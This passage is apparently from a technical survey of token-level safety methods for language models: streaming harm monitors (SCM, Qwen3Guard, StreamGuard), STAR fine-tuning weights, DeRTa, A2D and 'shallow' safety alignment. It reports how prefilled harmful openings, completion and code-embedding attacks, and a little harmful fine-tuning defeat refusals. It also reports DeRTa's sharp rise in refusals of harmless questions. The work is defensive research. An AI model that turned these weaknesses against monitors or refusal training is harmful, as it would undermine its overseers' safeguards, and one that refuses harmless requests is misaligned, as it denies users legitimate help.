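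The labelling model apparently never received the user's request. Its instructions mention a "USER_INPUT" to check for harmful content, but the template supplies only the response. The model can therefore use the rest of the response to judge a sentence, but not the user's question. It would give "Yes, that amount should be enough" the same label whether the user had asked about flour or poison.

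### Two labelling methods that did worse

Li and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing the harmful words. One compares a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of the same model, and marks a token if their probabilities for it differ by at least 0.5. The other asks GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marks the deleted words. They inspected the results by hand, found neither method reliable, and trained a small classifier on each set of labels:

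| Labelling method | Benign responses flagged (%) | Harmful responses missed (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in likelihood | 17.4 | 0.8 | 89.9 |
| Deletion | 5.6 | 9.0 | 92.8 |
| Word classes | 2.1 | 2.0 | 97.9 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses. It measures verdicts on whole responses, so the table doesn't show that the word-class rule marks the right words. The rule's labels follow from the sentence's label and the word's grammatical category. This makes them easy to learn, which may be part of the reason the rule scored best.

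Deletion comes closest to testing whether a word matters, and it may have deserved a better test. The prompt's examples delete "request" from a polite refusal and "regardless of" from a sentence about treating people with respect, so a model that copied them would mark harmless words. Even a perfect editor would have trouble with the A-B-C response. Deleting the name of any one remedy brings the dose below the limit, so an editor told to delete as little as possible would mark one name and leave the other two unmarked.

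### What the consistency filter removes

The filter keeps a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences is harmful, and a benign response only if none is.

| Verdict on the response | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14,064 | 12,837 | 1,227 (9%) |
| Benign | 29,564 | 16,245 | 13,319 (45%) |

The filter removes both kinds of mismatch between the parts and the whole. If the labelling model labels each of the three cold remedies harmless, the filter discards the A-B-C response. If it flags the advice to rub butter on a burn, the filter discards the reply that quotes this advice to reject it. Every remaining response therefore satisfies the multiple-instance assumption that a whole is bad if and only if some part is bad.

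Li and colleagues do not break these losses down by cause. Some of the 1,227 harmful responses may have contained sentences that were harmful only in combination, while others may reflect mistakes in the verdicts or the sentence labels. Mistakes alone could explain the loss of benign responses. If the labelling model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless sentences at random, a benign response of 12 sentences would survive with a probability of $0.95^{12}$, or 54 per cent. The observed survival rate for benign responses was 55 per cent. Such mistakes are plausible because the model was instructed to flag "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones.

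The number of responses that were harmful only in combination could also be higher than 1,227. The remaining harmful responses average 21 sentences, and the filter keeps a response if the model mistakenly flags even one. At the same error rate, about two thirds of responses made of 21 individually harmless sentences would pass the filter, and the blame would fall on whichever sentence the model happened to flag.

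### The Streaming Content Monitor

The classifier trained on FineHarm is called the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). It starts from a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. After each token, it reads the prompt and the response so far and outputs a score $c_t$ between 0 and 1. During training it also outputs a verdict on the whole response, $c_{\text{hol}}$, at the last token. Training reduces

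$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

The first two terms compare the token scores with the word labels and the verdict with the response's label. The third links the two kinds of output through the rule that a harmful response must contain a harmful token. The rule fails only when the response is harmful and no token is. If $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest token score, and the two events are treated as independent, the probability that the rule holds is

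$$1 - c_{\text{hol}}(1 - c_{\text{tok}}) = 1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}$$

and $L_{\text{logic}}$ is minus the logarithm of this number.

If the verdict is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the probability is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If the verdict is 0.2 and the highest token score is 0.9, the probability is about 0.98 and the loss is only 0.02. The logic term therefore does little to prevent false alarms on tokens in harmless responses, so $L_{\text{tok}}$ has to prevent them.

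A correct reader of the A-B-C response might produce the first of these cases if it scored each remedy as harmless. Training can reduce the loss by raising the highest token score or by lowering the verdict, and in this example the two pushes are about equally strong (3.2 and 2.9). Raising the score blames whichever token already scored highest, because taking the maximum ignores the others. Lowering the verdict teaches the model that the combination is safe. The monitor's design allows it to avoid this choice, since its score for a token in C can depend on A and B. But to learn that dependence, it would need correctly labelled examples, which the filter tends to remove.

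Removing the logic term lowered macro F1 from 97.9 to 92.5 for the middle-sized model and by about one point for the other two. Removing the token labels and keeping only the labels for whole responses led to frequent false alarms.

In use, the monitor stops a response once $k$ tokens have scored at least $\theta$:

$$\sum_{j \le t} \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge \theta] \ge k$$

Li and colleagues chose $k = 4$ and a $\theta$ of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the model. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increases precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowers recall from 0.99 to 0.91. The flagged tokens needn't be next to each other, and the count never resets, so false alarms become more likely as responses get longer. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 200, a harmless response of 1,000 tokens will collect five flags on average, and the monitor will probably stop it.

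### High scores on a filtered test set

All three sizes of the monitor scored above 95 in macro F1. The 7-billion-parameter version compares with other classifiers as follows:

| Classifier | Text that it judges | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SCM-7B | Partial response | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on verdicts | Complete response | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on verdicts | Partial response | 78.6 |
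| LlamaGuard3-8B | Complete response | 90.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Complete response | 76.5 |
| Google Perspective | Complete response | 75.5 |

On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18 per cent of their tokens. The third row is good evidence for training on partial text, because a classifier trained only on complete responses wrongly flagged 37 per cent of benign responses when it had to judge them as they grew.

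The test set is a tenth of the filtered data. Every harmful response in it contains a sentence that the labelling model marked as harmful, and no benign response does. A classifier that judged each sentence separately and flagged any response with a harmful sentence could therefore score 100. This means the test can't measure whether the monitor detects harm that arises only from sentences in combination, or whether it accepts a response that states a falsehood and then corrects it.

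The early stops are not evidence of foresight either. A third of the words in a harmful response are labelled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly through it. A detector that only recognised those words would usually reach four of them within about 15 words. The monitor took about 75 words, or 18 per cent of an average harmful response.

The prompt also helps predict whether a response is harmful, since only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses answer a harmless prompt. Labelling a response harmful whenever its prompt is harmful would give a macro F1 of about 78 on the whole dataset, higher than OpenAI Moderation or Perspective scored on the test set. Many of the mistakes would presumably be refusals, which a classifier can often recognise from the first few words.

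SCM-7B scored lower on other data. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured F1 for harmful responses only and reports scores of 59.8 on SafeRLHF, 83.4 on BeaverTails and 80.4 on Aegis2.0, compared with 97.2 on SCM-7B's own test set. Those datasets define harm differently, so a lower score doesn't always mean a worse judgement, and Fang and colleagues were comparing SCM-7B with their own method. Still, the gap suggests that much of the original score came from the match between training and test data.

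### Token-weighted DPO

Li and colleagues also tried the monitor's scores as training penalties. Their version of DPO multiplies each rejected token's reward $r_t^-$ by its harm score $s_t$, so that the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^{+} - \sum_t s_t\, r_t^{-}\Big)$$

A token with a score near 0 then gets almost no penalty. However, the weights apply only to the rejected response. If both responses begin with the same words, the reward and the penalty on those words no longer cancel. With $\beta = 0.1$ and scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for A, B and C, the segments have these coefficients at the start of training:

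| Preferred response | Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a different first word | Ordinary DPO | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Refusal with a different first word | Token-weighted | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.045 |
| A, B, end | Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| A, B, end | Token-weighted | +0.045 | +0.045 | −0.045 |

The weights protect harmless text well when the preferred response is a refusal. But when the two responses share an opening, the weights make that opening more likely, even if the model tends to continue it harmfully.

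The experiment used the uncensored Llama model and preference pairs from SafeRLHF. GPT-4.1 scored the trained models' responses from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less harmful ones:

| Category of harm | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | 2.30 | 2.60 | 7.20 |
| Insult | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.60 |
| Pornographic | 3.33 | 4.11 | 5.11 |
| Immoral | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
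| Crime | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Social bias | 5.29 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Privacy | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Physical harm | 3.90 | 5.70 | 3.90 |

Token weights gave a better score than ordinary DPO in six categories, but emotional harm accounts for most of the overall gain. Without it, the averages are 3.8 and 3.6. For physical harm, ordinary DPO improved the score by 1.8 points and the token-weighted version didn't improve it. Dangerous instructions may consist largely of ordinary words that the monitor scores low, whereas cruelty tends to show in the words themselves. That would fit the way FineHarm's labels work, but chance could also explain the difference. In six of the eight categories, every average is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests only about ten prompts in each.

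The two methods also used different values of $\beta$, 0.1 for ordinary DPO and 0.05 for the token-weighted version. A smaller $\beta$ usually lets a model move further from its starting point, so some of the gain may come from that setting. A single model did all the judging. Helpfulness fell from 6.86 before training to 5.61 with ordinary DPO and 5.42 with token weights. Li and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

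### Finding the first unsafe token by sampling continuations

The developers of the Qwen language models also built Qwen3Guard. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative version, which judges complete text, and a streaming version, which classifies the response after every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. "Controversial" covers text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy applied.

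Qwen3Guard turns verdicts on whole responses into token labels to train its streaming version. The method is adapted from one in mathematics that samples continuations of a partial solution to check whether a step still leads to the right answer. For each position $i$ in a harmful response, several language models continue the prefix $P_i$, and the generative version judges each completed response. The position passes the first test if at least 85 per cent of the completions are judged unsafe or controversial. In a pilot study, labels based on this threshold agreed well with human labels.

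This test alone would flag too many harmless openings, because a model that tends to comply with a harmful request will produce unsafe continuations from almost any beginning. In a second test, a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges only the prefix and is instructed not to guess what comes next. The first token that both tests flag is the boundary. That token and every later one receive the response's label, and all earlier tokens are labelled safe.

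Each test prevents a different mistake. In the reply about the burn, the judge might label the advice to rub butter on it unsafe when it stands alone. But if most continuations reject the advice, fewer than 85 per cent will be unsafe, so the boundary isn't there. In the A-B-C response, suppose again that 36 per cent of continuations are harmful after A and 90 per cent after B. The prefix A-B passes the continuation test, but a judge who sees only those two remedies should find them safe, so the boundary falls within C, at about the point where the third remedy becomes clear.

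Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use sampled continuations without a boundary. Their classifier, StreamGuard, learns to predict the average harm score of 16 continuations, four from each of four models. They also point out that copying a response's verdict onto all its tokens would teach a classifier that openings such as "I" and "The" are unsafe. For the same A-B-C response, the rules give these labels:

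| Labelling rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict copied to every token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FineHarm, if the labelling model flags only C | 0 | 0 | 1 for nouns, verbs and adjectives |
| FineHarm, if it flags no sentence | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded |
| Qwen3Guard's continuation test alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both Qwen3Guard tests | 0 | 0 | 1 from the boundary |
| StreamGuard | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

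Qwen3Guard's rule can label the same recommendation as safe after one opening and unsafe after another, regardless of its nouns and verbs. FineHarm can do this only if its labelling model detects the combination when sorting sentences, and even then the word classes don't help explain why C is dangerous. Qwen3Guard's judges must also detect the combination, and its sampling takes a lot of computation. With ten continuations per position, a 400-token response needs 4,000 continuations.

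### Labels for stopping a response, not for penalising it

Qwen3Guard's labels also mark harmless text as unsafe if it comes after the boundary. In an example from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a user asks how to poison themselves with carbon monoxide. Annotators marked the second sentence of the reply as the first unsafe one. The fourth sentence, about keeping a home well ventilated, is sound safety advice, but the training rule would label all its tokens unsafe. Those labels are correct if they mean that the response so far contains something harmful, but using them to penalize the model that wrote the response would discourage the advice. FineHarm's rule would not mark that sentence as harmful, provided that the labelling model judged it harmless.

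The Qwen team connected the streaming version to a system that holds back the latest 40 tokens, discards them if the classifier raises an alarm and lets the model try again, up to five times. With this system, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that one judge considered safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. The team did not use the token labels as penalties, so a false alarm on a harmless opening only delays the response.

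Qwen3Guard used its generative version's verdict on the whole text to train the model that writes the responses. Rewarding only safe verdicts made Qwen3-4B refuse 96.6 per cent of test prompts, most of them harmful, up from 12.9 per cent before. With a reward that also measured helpfulness and penalised refusals, it refused 5.3 per cent, and another guard model rated 98.1 per cent of its responses safe.

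### How well the boundary labels work

The streaming version flags a response when it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial. The largest streaming model averaged an F1 of 81.1 on English responses, compared with 83.9 for the generative version, which reads the complete text. Both averages are somewhat inflated because they use whichever treatment of controversial text suits each dataset better.

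People often disagreed about which token was the first unsafe one, so the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence instead. The classifier's first alarm fell in that sentence in about 86 per cent of 813 harmful responses. But Kavumba and colleagues report that the marked sentence is the opening sentence in 91 per cent of these responses, so a program that always raised an alarm at the second token would do better. The set also contains no harmless responses, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. In a separate set of 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67 per cent of the time.

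Kavumba and colleagues ran StreamGuard on the same 813 responses and counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. StreamGuard was on time for 92.6 per cent and missed 4.9 per cent, compared with 89.9 and 7.9 per cent for the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode. On harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones, the two had nearly equal false-alarm rates (4.5 and 4.6 per cent), so predicting future harm didn't cause more false alarms on those responses. However, most of the 813 responses become harmful too early to show how the methods handle a long harmless opening.

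Fang and colleagues measured timing more directly in a smaller test. Annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses, chosen because the harmful passages were easy to locate. Both SCM-7B and Qwen3Guard's largest streaming model tended to stop before that token. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to single keywords, but the early stops could also be correct predictions if the responses were already likely to turn harmful by then. Restarting the model that wrote the responses from each stopping point and counting the harmful continuations would help separate the two explanations.

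## STAR and DeRTa: training on responses that turn harmful partway

Qwen3Guard's token labels determine when to interrupt a response. STAR and DeRTa instead use responses that turn harmful partway to train the model that writes responses. STAR, from *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), is a guard model's score for every prefix of a response, and it determines how strongly the writing model imitates each part. DeRTa, which Yuan, Jiao and colleagues introduced in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024, published at ACL 2025), trains the model to break off and refuse from any point in a harmful response, without scoring the harmful text.

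### Guard scores as weights on imitation

STAR is meant for fine-tuning, in which further training adapts a finished model to a particular task. Some companies sell this as a service, training a model to imitate the answers in a customer's example questions and answers. If some answers are harmful, the model can lose its safety training. A common defence is to discard every example that a guard model flags. This also discards the harmless text in those examples, and the model still imitates in full any harmful response that the guard misses.

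STAR stands for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response. A program gives the guard the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of the response, and reads off the guard's logits for the words "safe" and "unsafe". The score is

$$s_t = \sigma(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{unsafe}})$$

so a difference of 3 gives a score of 0.95 and a difference of −3 gives 0.05. To save computation, the program does this only once per chunk of $M$ tokens and applies the result to the whole chunk. If $s_k$ is the score at the end of chunk $k$, training reduces

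$$\sum_k \sum_{t \in \text{chunk } k} \Big[ -s_k \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1-s_k)\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t \Big]$$

The first term rewards imitation. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are the same. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, which is the safe model before fine-tuning. In most experiments $\lambda$ was 0.5 and $M$ was 5.

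Training on a chunk with a score near 1 is ordinary imitation. A chunk with a score of 0 has no effect at first, because the trained model and the reference model start out identical and the KL term has no gradient. Later, if other examples have moved the trained model, the chunk pulls it back toward the reference model. The loss never directly pushes a harmful token's probability below the reference model's. If a harmless opening is wrongly scored as harmful, the model therefore doesn't learn to imitate it, whereas in DPO or GRPO the same mistake would make the opening less likely.

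In the clearest example, a user asks for a script that attacks a database. The response refuses, then announces a sample script for robbing a bank's customers, then refuses again. The score rises during the first refusal, drops sharply at the announcement and rises again at the end. Weighting tokens by this score trains the model to imitate both refusals and largely ignore the offer between them. The second refusal may be more useful for training because it follows a harmful passage.

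### How much safety the weights preserve

In the harshest test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PureBad, a set of only harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged safe on two sets of harmful requests, and the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Fine-tuning | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 90.2 | 47.5 |
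| Imitating every example | 4.9 | 3.3 | 47.2 |
| Discarding flagged examples | 56.4 | 79.2 | 47.3 |
| STAR weights | 72.1 | 89.4 | 47.3 |

PureBad contains nothing worth learning, so the best possible result is an unchanged model, and training with STAR weights came close to that. This is good protection, but it doesn't show that the weights can separate good text from bad.

Training on school mathematics problems mixed with 5 per cent harmful examples is a fairer test. With STAR weights, 95.0 per cent of the AdvBench responses were safe, compared with 55.2 per cent after discarding flagged examples and 4.2 per cent after plain imitation. Accuracy in mathematics was also highest with STAR weights, at 36.4 per cent, compared with 34.7 and 33.0 per cent for the other two methods. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful responses that open with a harmless sentence, 91.9 per cent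 of its AdvBench responses were safe with STAR weights and 3.7 per cent with plain imitation. Added text can also mislead a guard model about a response as a whole. When the training examples contained such text, 14.8 per cent of the model's responses were safe after discarding flagged examples, compared with 84.6 per cent with STAR weights.

### Harm so far or harm to come

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* presents the score as an estimate of how likely a response is to remain safe if it continues, which would make it a kind of prefix value. But unlike the labels for Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard, the score is calculated without any continuations. Like RED's scores for fragments, it comes from a model that generally learned from finished text, so it may instead reflect whether the text so far is safe. These two interpretations give different scores for the A-B-C response,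 in which the third cold remedy makes the dose dangerous. If 90 per cent of continuations after A and B are harmful, the score at that point should be 0.10 if it estimates whether the response will remain safe, but 1 if it measures only the safety of the text so far.

If the score measures the harm in the response so far, the model learns the first two recommendations in full. Both are sensible, but a response that opens with them usually goes on to the third. If the score instead measures the harm still to come, the model learns little of B, even though many good answers contain it.

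We can't tell from the response about the database which meaning is right. Its middle sentence introduces a script, but the response never includes one, so a guard could reasonably treat the final refusal as a repair. If the response had included the script, the refusal would not repair anything, and the score should stay low. The same is true when a response reveals a private address.

The guard also takes the prompt as input, so a harmless chunk can get a low score because of the prompt alone. For example, "First, make a list of everything you need" will probably score badly after a question about a robbery. On PureBad, the average score was near zero from the start of the responses, before they could have contained much harm, so the prompt or the responses' willing tone must account for most of the low score.

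A low score here is a reasonable prediction of where the response is heading, since the model has begun to comply, but it is wrong as a judgment of the words themselves. This matters little if the request really is harmful. But if the guard misclassifies a harmless request as harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, the model may learn almost nothing from a good answer. The capability tests would probably miss this problem because they covered general knowledge, science and mathematics, where questions seldom sound dangerous. Scoring the same chunk after a harmless prompt would be a simple way to measure how much the prompt affects the score.

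### A bound that depends on the guard only indirectly

The researchers also prove a limit on the harm that fine-tuning can add. $\mathrm{Harm}(\pi)$ is the proportion of a model's responses that are harmful, $\varepsilon$ is the average KL divergence between the complete responses of the fine-tuned and reference models, and $\delta(M)$ is the guard's worst-case rate of missing a harmful chunk of length $M$. Then

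$$\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_\theta) \le \mathrm{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta(M)$$

If the reference model is harmful 5 per cent of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the guard misses 3 per cent, the limit is 5 + 20 + 3 = 28 per cent.

The last term is unnecessary. An earlier step of the proof gives the limit $\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which is 15 per cent with the same numbers and has no separate term for guard errors. Those errors still matter because they affect $\varepsilon$. If the guard accepts a harmful chunk, the model imitates it and moves away from the reference. The term $\delta(M)$ is also less informative than it looks. The score for a given text never varies, so a guard either always misses a particular chunk or always catches it, and a single missed chunk makes the worst-case rate 1.

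This part of the proof also relies on the multiple-instance assumption, so a "harmful chunk" in the A-B-C response must mean a chunk that is harmful when judged together with everything before it.

In the experiments, shorter chunks generally helped. With misleading text added to the harmful examples, 73.6 per cent of HEx-PHI responses were safe for $M = 1$ and 65.2 per cent for $M = 15$. One reason is that harmless words in the chunk where the harm begins share its low score, and the reverse happens where the harm ends. Scoring 100 PureBad examples took about 1.9 minutes with $M = 1$ and 0.4 minutes with $M = 5$.

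A guard's error rate on complete responses predicted poorly how much safety STAR preserved. Llama Guard-3-8B missed 18 per cent of PureBad and Granite Guardian-3.1-2B missed only 3 per cent, yet STAR preserved slightly more safety with weights from Llama Guard (90.2 against 89.4 per cent on AdvBench). When the researchers used the guards to discard whole examples instead, Llama Guard preserved less safety than Granite Guardian (56.4 against 79.2 per cent). A guard that accepts a complete response may still have given low scores to many of the response's prefixes.

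### Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens

STAR's loss and its bound both rely on the reference model being safe. But a model that refuses harmful requests may not be safe halfway through a harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared safety-trained models with their base models on the same harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

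Changing only the opening of a response can make a model look safe. The base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4 per cent, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1 per cent. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

The protection is correspondingly easy to lose. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models responded harmfully more than half the time, compared with almost never without those tokens. Six training updates on 100 harmful examples raised one model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the largest changes were again at the first tokens.

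Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't naturally begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, penalties apply only to text the model writes. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever writes the later tokens of a harmful answer, so those tokens go almost unpenalised, even though they are clearly harmful.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, propose two causes, both involving gradients. They argue that a late prediction draws on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient, and that early tokens influence every later prediction, so early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 early in the response to about 0.5 later. This is the pattern they set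 out to explain, so it can't confirm either cause.

A simpler mechanism may account for much of it. As with the penalties in GRPO, the change in a token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability. After "Sorry, I can't help with", the word "that" may already have a probability of 0.95, so training on the later words of a refusal changes the model little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that updates from imitation and DPO can remain small at late positions through repeated training steps. It suggests disrupting the pattern at late positions instead.

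Protecting only the first tokens fails when the harm begins later. Qi and colleagues also proposed a fine-tuning method that strongly limits how much fine-tuning can change the first five tokens. In the STAR experiments with harmless openings, where the harm begins after those five, only 1.0 per cent of AdvBench responses remained safe. On the mixture with 5 per cent harmful examples, accuracy in mathematics was 12.4 per cent, about a third of the accuracy with STAR weights, presumably because the first tokens of a solution also matter. The method may need separate settings for each model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which Qi and colleagues had chosen settings, it kept 95.4 per cent of AdvBench responses safe after fine-tuning on PureBad.

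### DeRTa: a refusal from every position

Yuan and colleagues found the same concentration in where refusals occur. When two Llama 3 models refused, the refusal words came within the first five tokens 99.5 per cent of the time. DeRTa (decoupled refusal training) uses harmful questions $x$, each with a safe response $r$ and a harmful response $\hat r$. For each question it reduces

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, \hat r_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x, \hat r_{<t})$$

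The first part of DeRTa's training cuts the harmful response at a random length $k$, puts the fragment after the question and trains the model to continue with the complete refusal. The fragment is only context, so the model doesn't learn to write it. DOOR later used the same idea, and Qi and colleagues also used it in their own remedy. This part teaches one switch to refusal per example. The second part makes "sorry" the correct next word at every position in the harmful response, so a 200-token response teaches 200 switches.

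The method does not require anyone to decide which of those tokens were harmful, and it does not penalize any token directly. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so raising the probability of "sorry" lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose the next token of the harmful response has a probability of 0.9. With a step size of 1, an explicit penalty of −1 would lower its logit by only 0.1, whereas training towards "sorry" lowers it by 0.9. Where the model is confident in the harmful response, the method therefore discourages it more strongly than a penalty would, and it also trains the model on what to write instead.

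The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-70B. One attack embeds the request in a programming task, so the request becomes clear only as the code grows. Another presents the request as text to complete.

| Safety training | Programming attack | Completion attack | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0 | 95.0 | 70.6 |
| With refusals after a harmful opening | 88.0 | 25.0 | 47.3 |
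| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| With both | 21.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Most of the gain clearly comes from teaching the change at every position. The harmful responses alone don't explain it, because the programming attack still succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time after DPO training on the same safety data. DPO training makes the whole harmful response less likely, but includes no examples of abandoning one partway.

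A late refusal does little good if the model has already given dangerous instructions. Yuan and colleagues tested for this by counting any response with at least one harmful step as a successful attack. The average success rate rose only from 8.8 to 9.5 per cent, so the model usually stopped before giving a harmful step.

DeRTa also greatly increased refusals of harmless requests, from 18.8 to 64.0 per cent on XSTest, the set of harmless questions with alarming words. An average of three helpfulness tests barely changed (81.9 to 81.4), which suggests that STAR's capability tests could also have missed such an increase. Adding 200 XSTest questions to DeRTa's training data reduced refusals to 18.0 per cent but raised the average attack success to 13.2 per cent. Yuan and colleagues measured refusals on the remaining XSTest questions, which closely resemble the added ones, so the improvement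 may be smaller on other harmless requests.

The formula helps explain the extra refusals. "Sorry" is the target at every position, including the first, where the model has read only the question, and those after openings such as "To do this", which suit any question. This training relies on the question being harmful, but in the A-B-C example the user only wants to know what to take for a cold. Applied to that response, DeRTa would teach the model to apologise before naming any remedy. A developer could instead start the second sum at the boundary found by Qwen3Guard's two tests, where the third remedy becomes clear, but Yuan and colleagues did not try this.

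### A2D: ending the text at any position

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. A harmful passage can therefore appear in the middle before the beginning exists, and a refusal at the start offers little protection. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *A2D* that safety training in these models is shallow too, because its effect fades after the first few filling steps.

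Jeung and colleagues' method hides randomly chosen tokens in a harmful response and trains the model to fill every blank with the end-of-text marker. The procedure treats the whole response as one harmful span, so a hidden "the" gets the same target as the name of a weapon, although they describe the method as ending the text inside harmful spans. For safe responses, including refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to restore the original words.

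As in the weakest-link method, the safe examples protect harmless text. Suppose that A is hidden, that the visible words fit a harmful response and a safe one equally well, and that three quarters of such training examples come from harmful responses. The loss is then lowest if the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.75. That probability is a forecast based on the visible text, and it can rise to 1 if C is visible as well as B. The judgement on A therefore depends on text that comes after it, which a score for a prefix cannot take into account.

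Across five kinds of attack, A2D reduced the average success rate from 60.2 to 6.8 per cent for the model LLaDA and from 40.2 to 2.8 per cent for the model Dream. For an attack that supplies a harmful text with blanks to fill in, the success rate on LLaDA fell from 82.9 to 1.3 per cent. The divergence from the base model also stayed high throughout the filling process.

A2D caused no refusals on XSTest. On 70 long, harmless prompts that look dangerous, the share that LLaDA answered fell from 55.7 to 47.1 per cent after the extra training, while the share that the newer LLaDA-1.5 answered rose from 45.7 to 54.3 per cent. Each change amounts to only six answers.

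Some later work still intervenes near the beginning of the response, but in a different form. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment and then a decision, which determines what it writes next. It differs from the model without this training throughout the assessment, and most near the decision.

### What counts as a safety token in fine-tuning

Two studies from March 2026 try to protect a model during fine-tuning by singling out the tokens that matter for safety. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, look for dangerous tokens in the customer's data. They train one copy of the model on harmful examples and another on useful ones, and give each token the score

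$$S_t = \log \pi_{\text{harmful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{useful}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of 0.3 under the first copy and 0.03 under the second scores 2.3. The model then trains on all tokens except the 10% with the highest scores.

Li and colleagues first found that ordinary fine-tuning moved a model towards the harmful copy most in the first few tokens, but that other large shifts came later, some at words with no obvious connection to harm. Excluding the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but worse at its task, while excluding the highest-scoring tokens improved both safety and task performance. GPT-4o rated the resulting model above an ordinarily fine-tuned one in 87.5 per cent of comparisons on HEx-PHI and 68.4 per cent on general tasks, compared with 68.8 and 57.4 per cent for SEAL, an earlier method that discards whole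 examples. Discarding whole examples by their average token score also did much worse, which is direct evidence that choosing individual tokens helped.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, count words rather than occurrences. They let a safety-trained model respond to harmful questions and averaged, over all positions, how much more probable each vocabulary item was than under the base model. The 50 items with the largest increases are their safety tokens. They include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "but", and even the comma. The phrase has further meanings in related work:

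| Source | What the term refers to | Fixed list? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: unsafe tokens | Training tokens that suit the harmful copy better than the useful one | No |
| Wang and colleagues: safety tokens | 50 vocabulary items that safety training made more likely | Yes |
| Bach and colleagues: base-favoured tokens | Items still more likely under the base model after a given prefix | No |
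| *Any-Depth Alignment*: safety tokens | Markers that normally introduce the model's turn | Yes |

The last entry, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserts such a marker partway through a response and reads the model's internal state there. That state separates harmful from harmless responses much better than the state at the last written word. Bach and colleagues' tokens are mostly punctuation and formatting, so they indicate where safety training had little effect rather than which words do harm. Of the four, only the score used by Li and colleagues could single out the third cold remedy because of the two before it, and only if the harmful examples had taught that combination.

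Wang and colleagues tested their list on the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Adding 5 to the logits of the 50 items reduced the attack success rate from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, while doing the same for random items had almost no effect. Banning the 50 items raised the rate only to 41.5 per cent. Boosting these words is evidently enough to produce refusals, but the smaller effect of banning them is weaker support for the claim that safety depends on them. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies a word's odds by about 148, so the boost may also make the model refuse many harmless questions.

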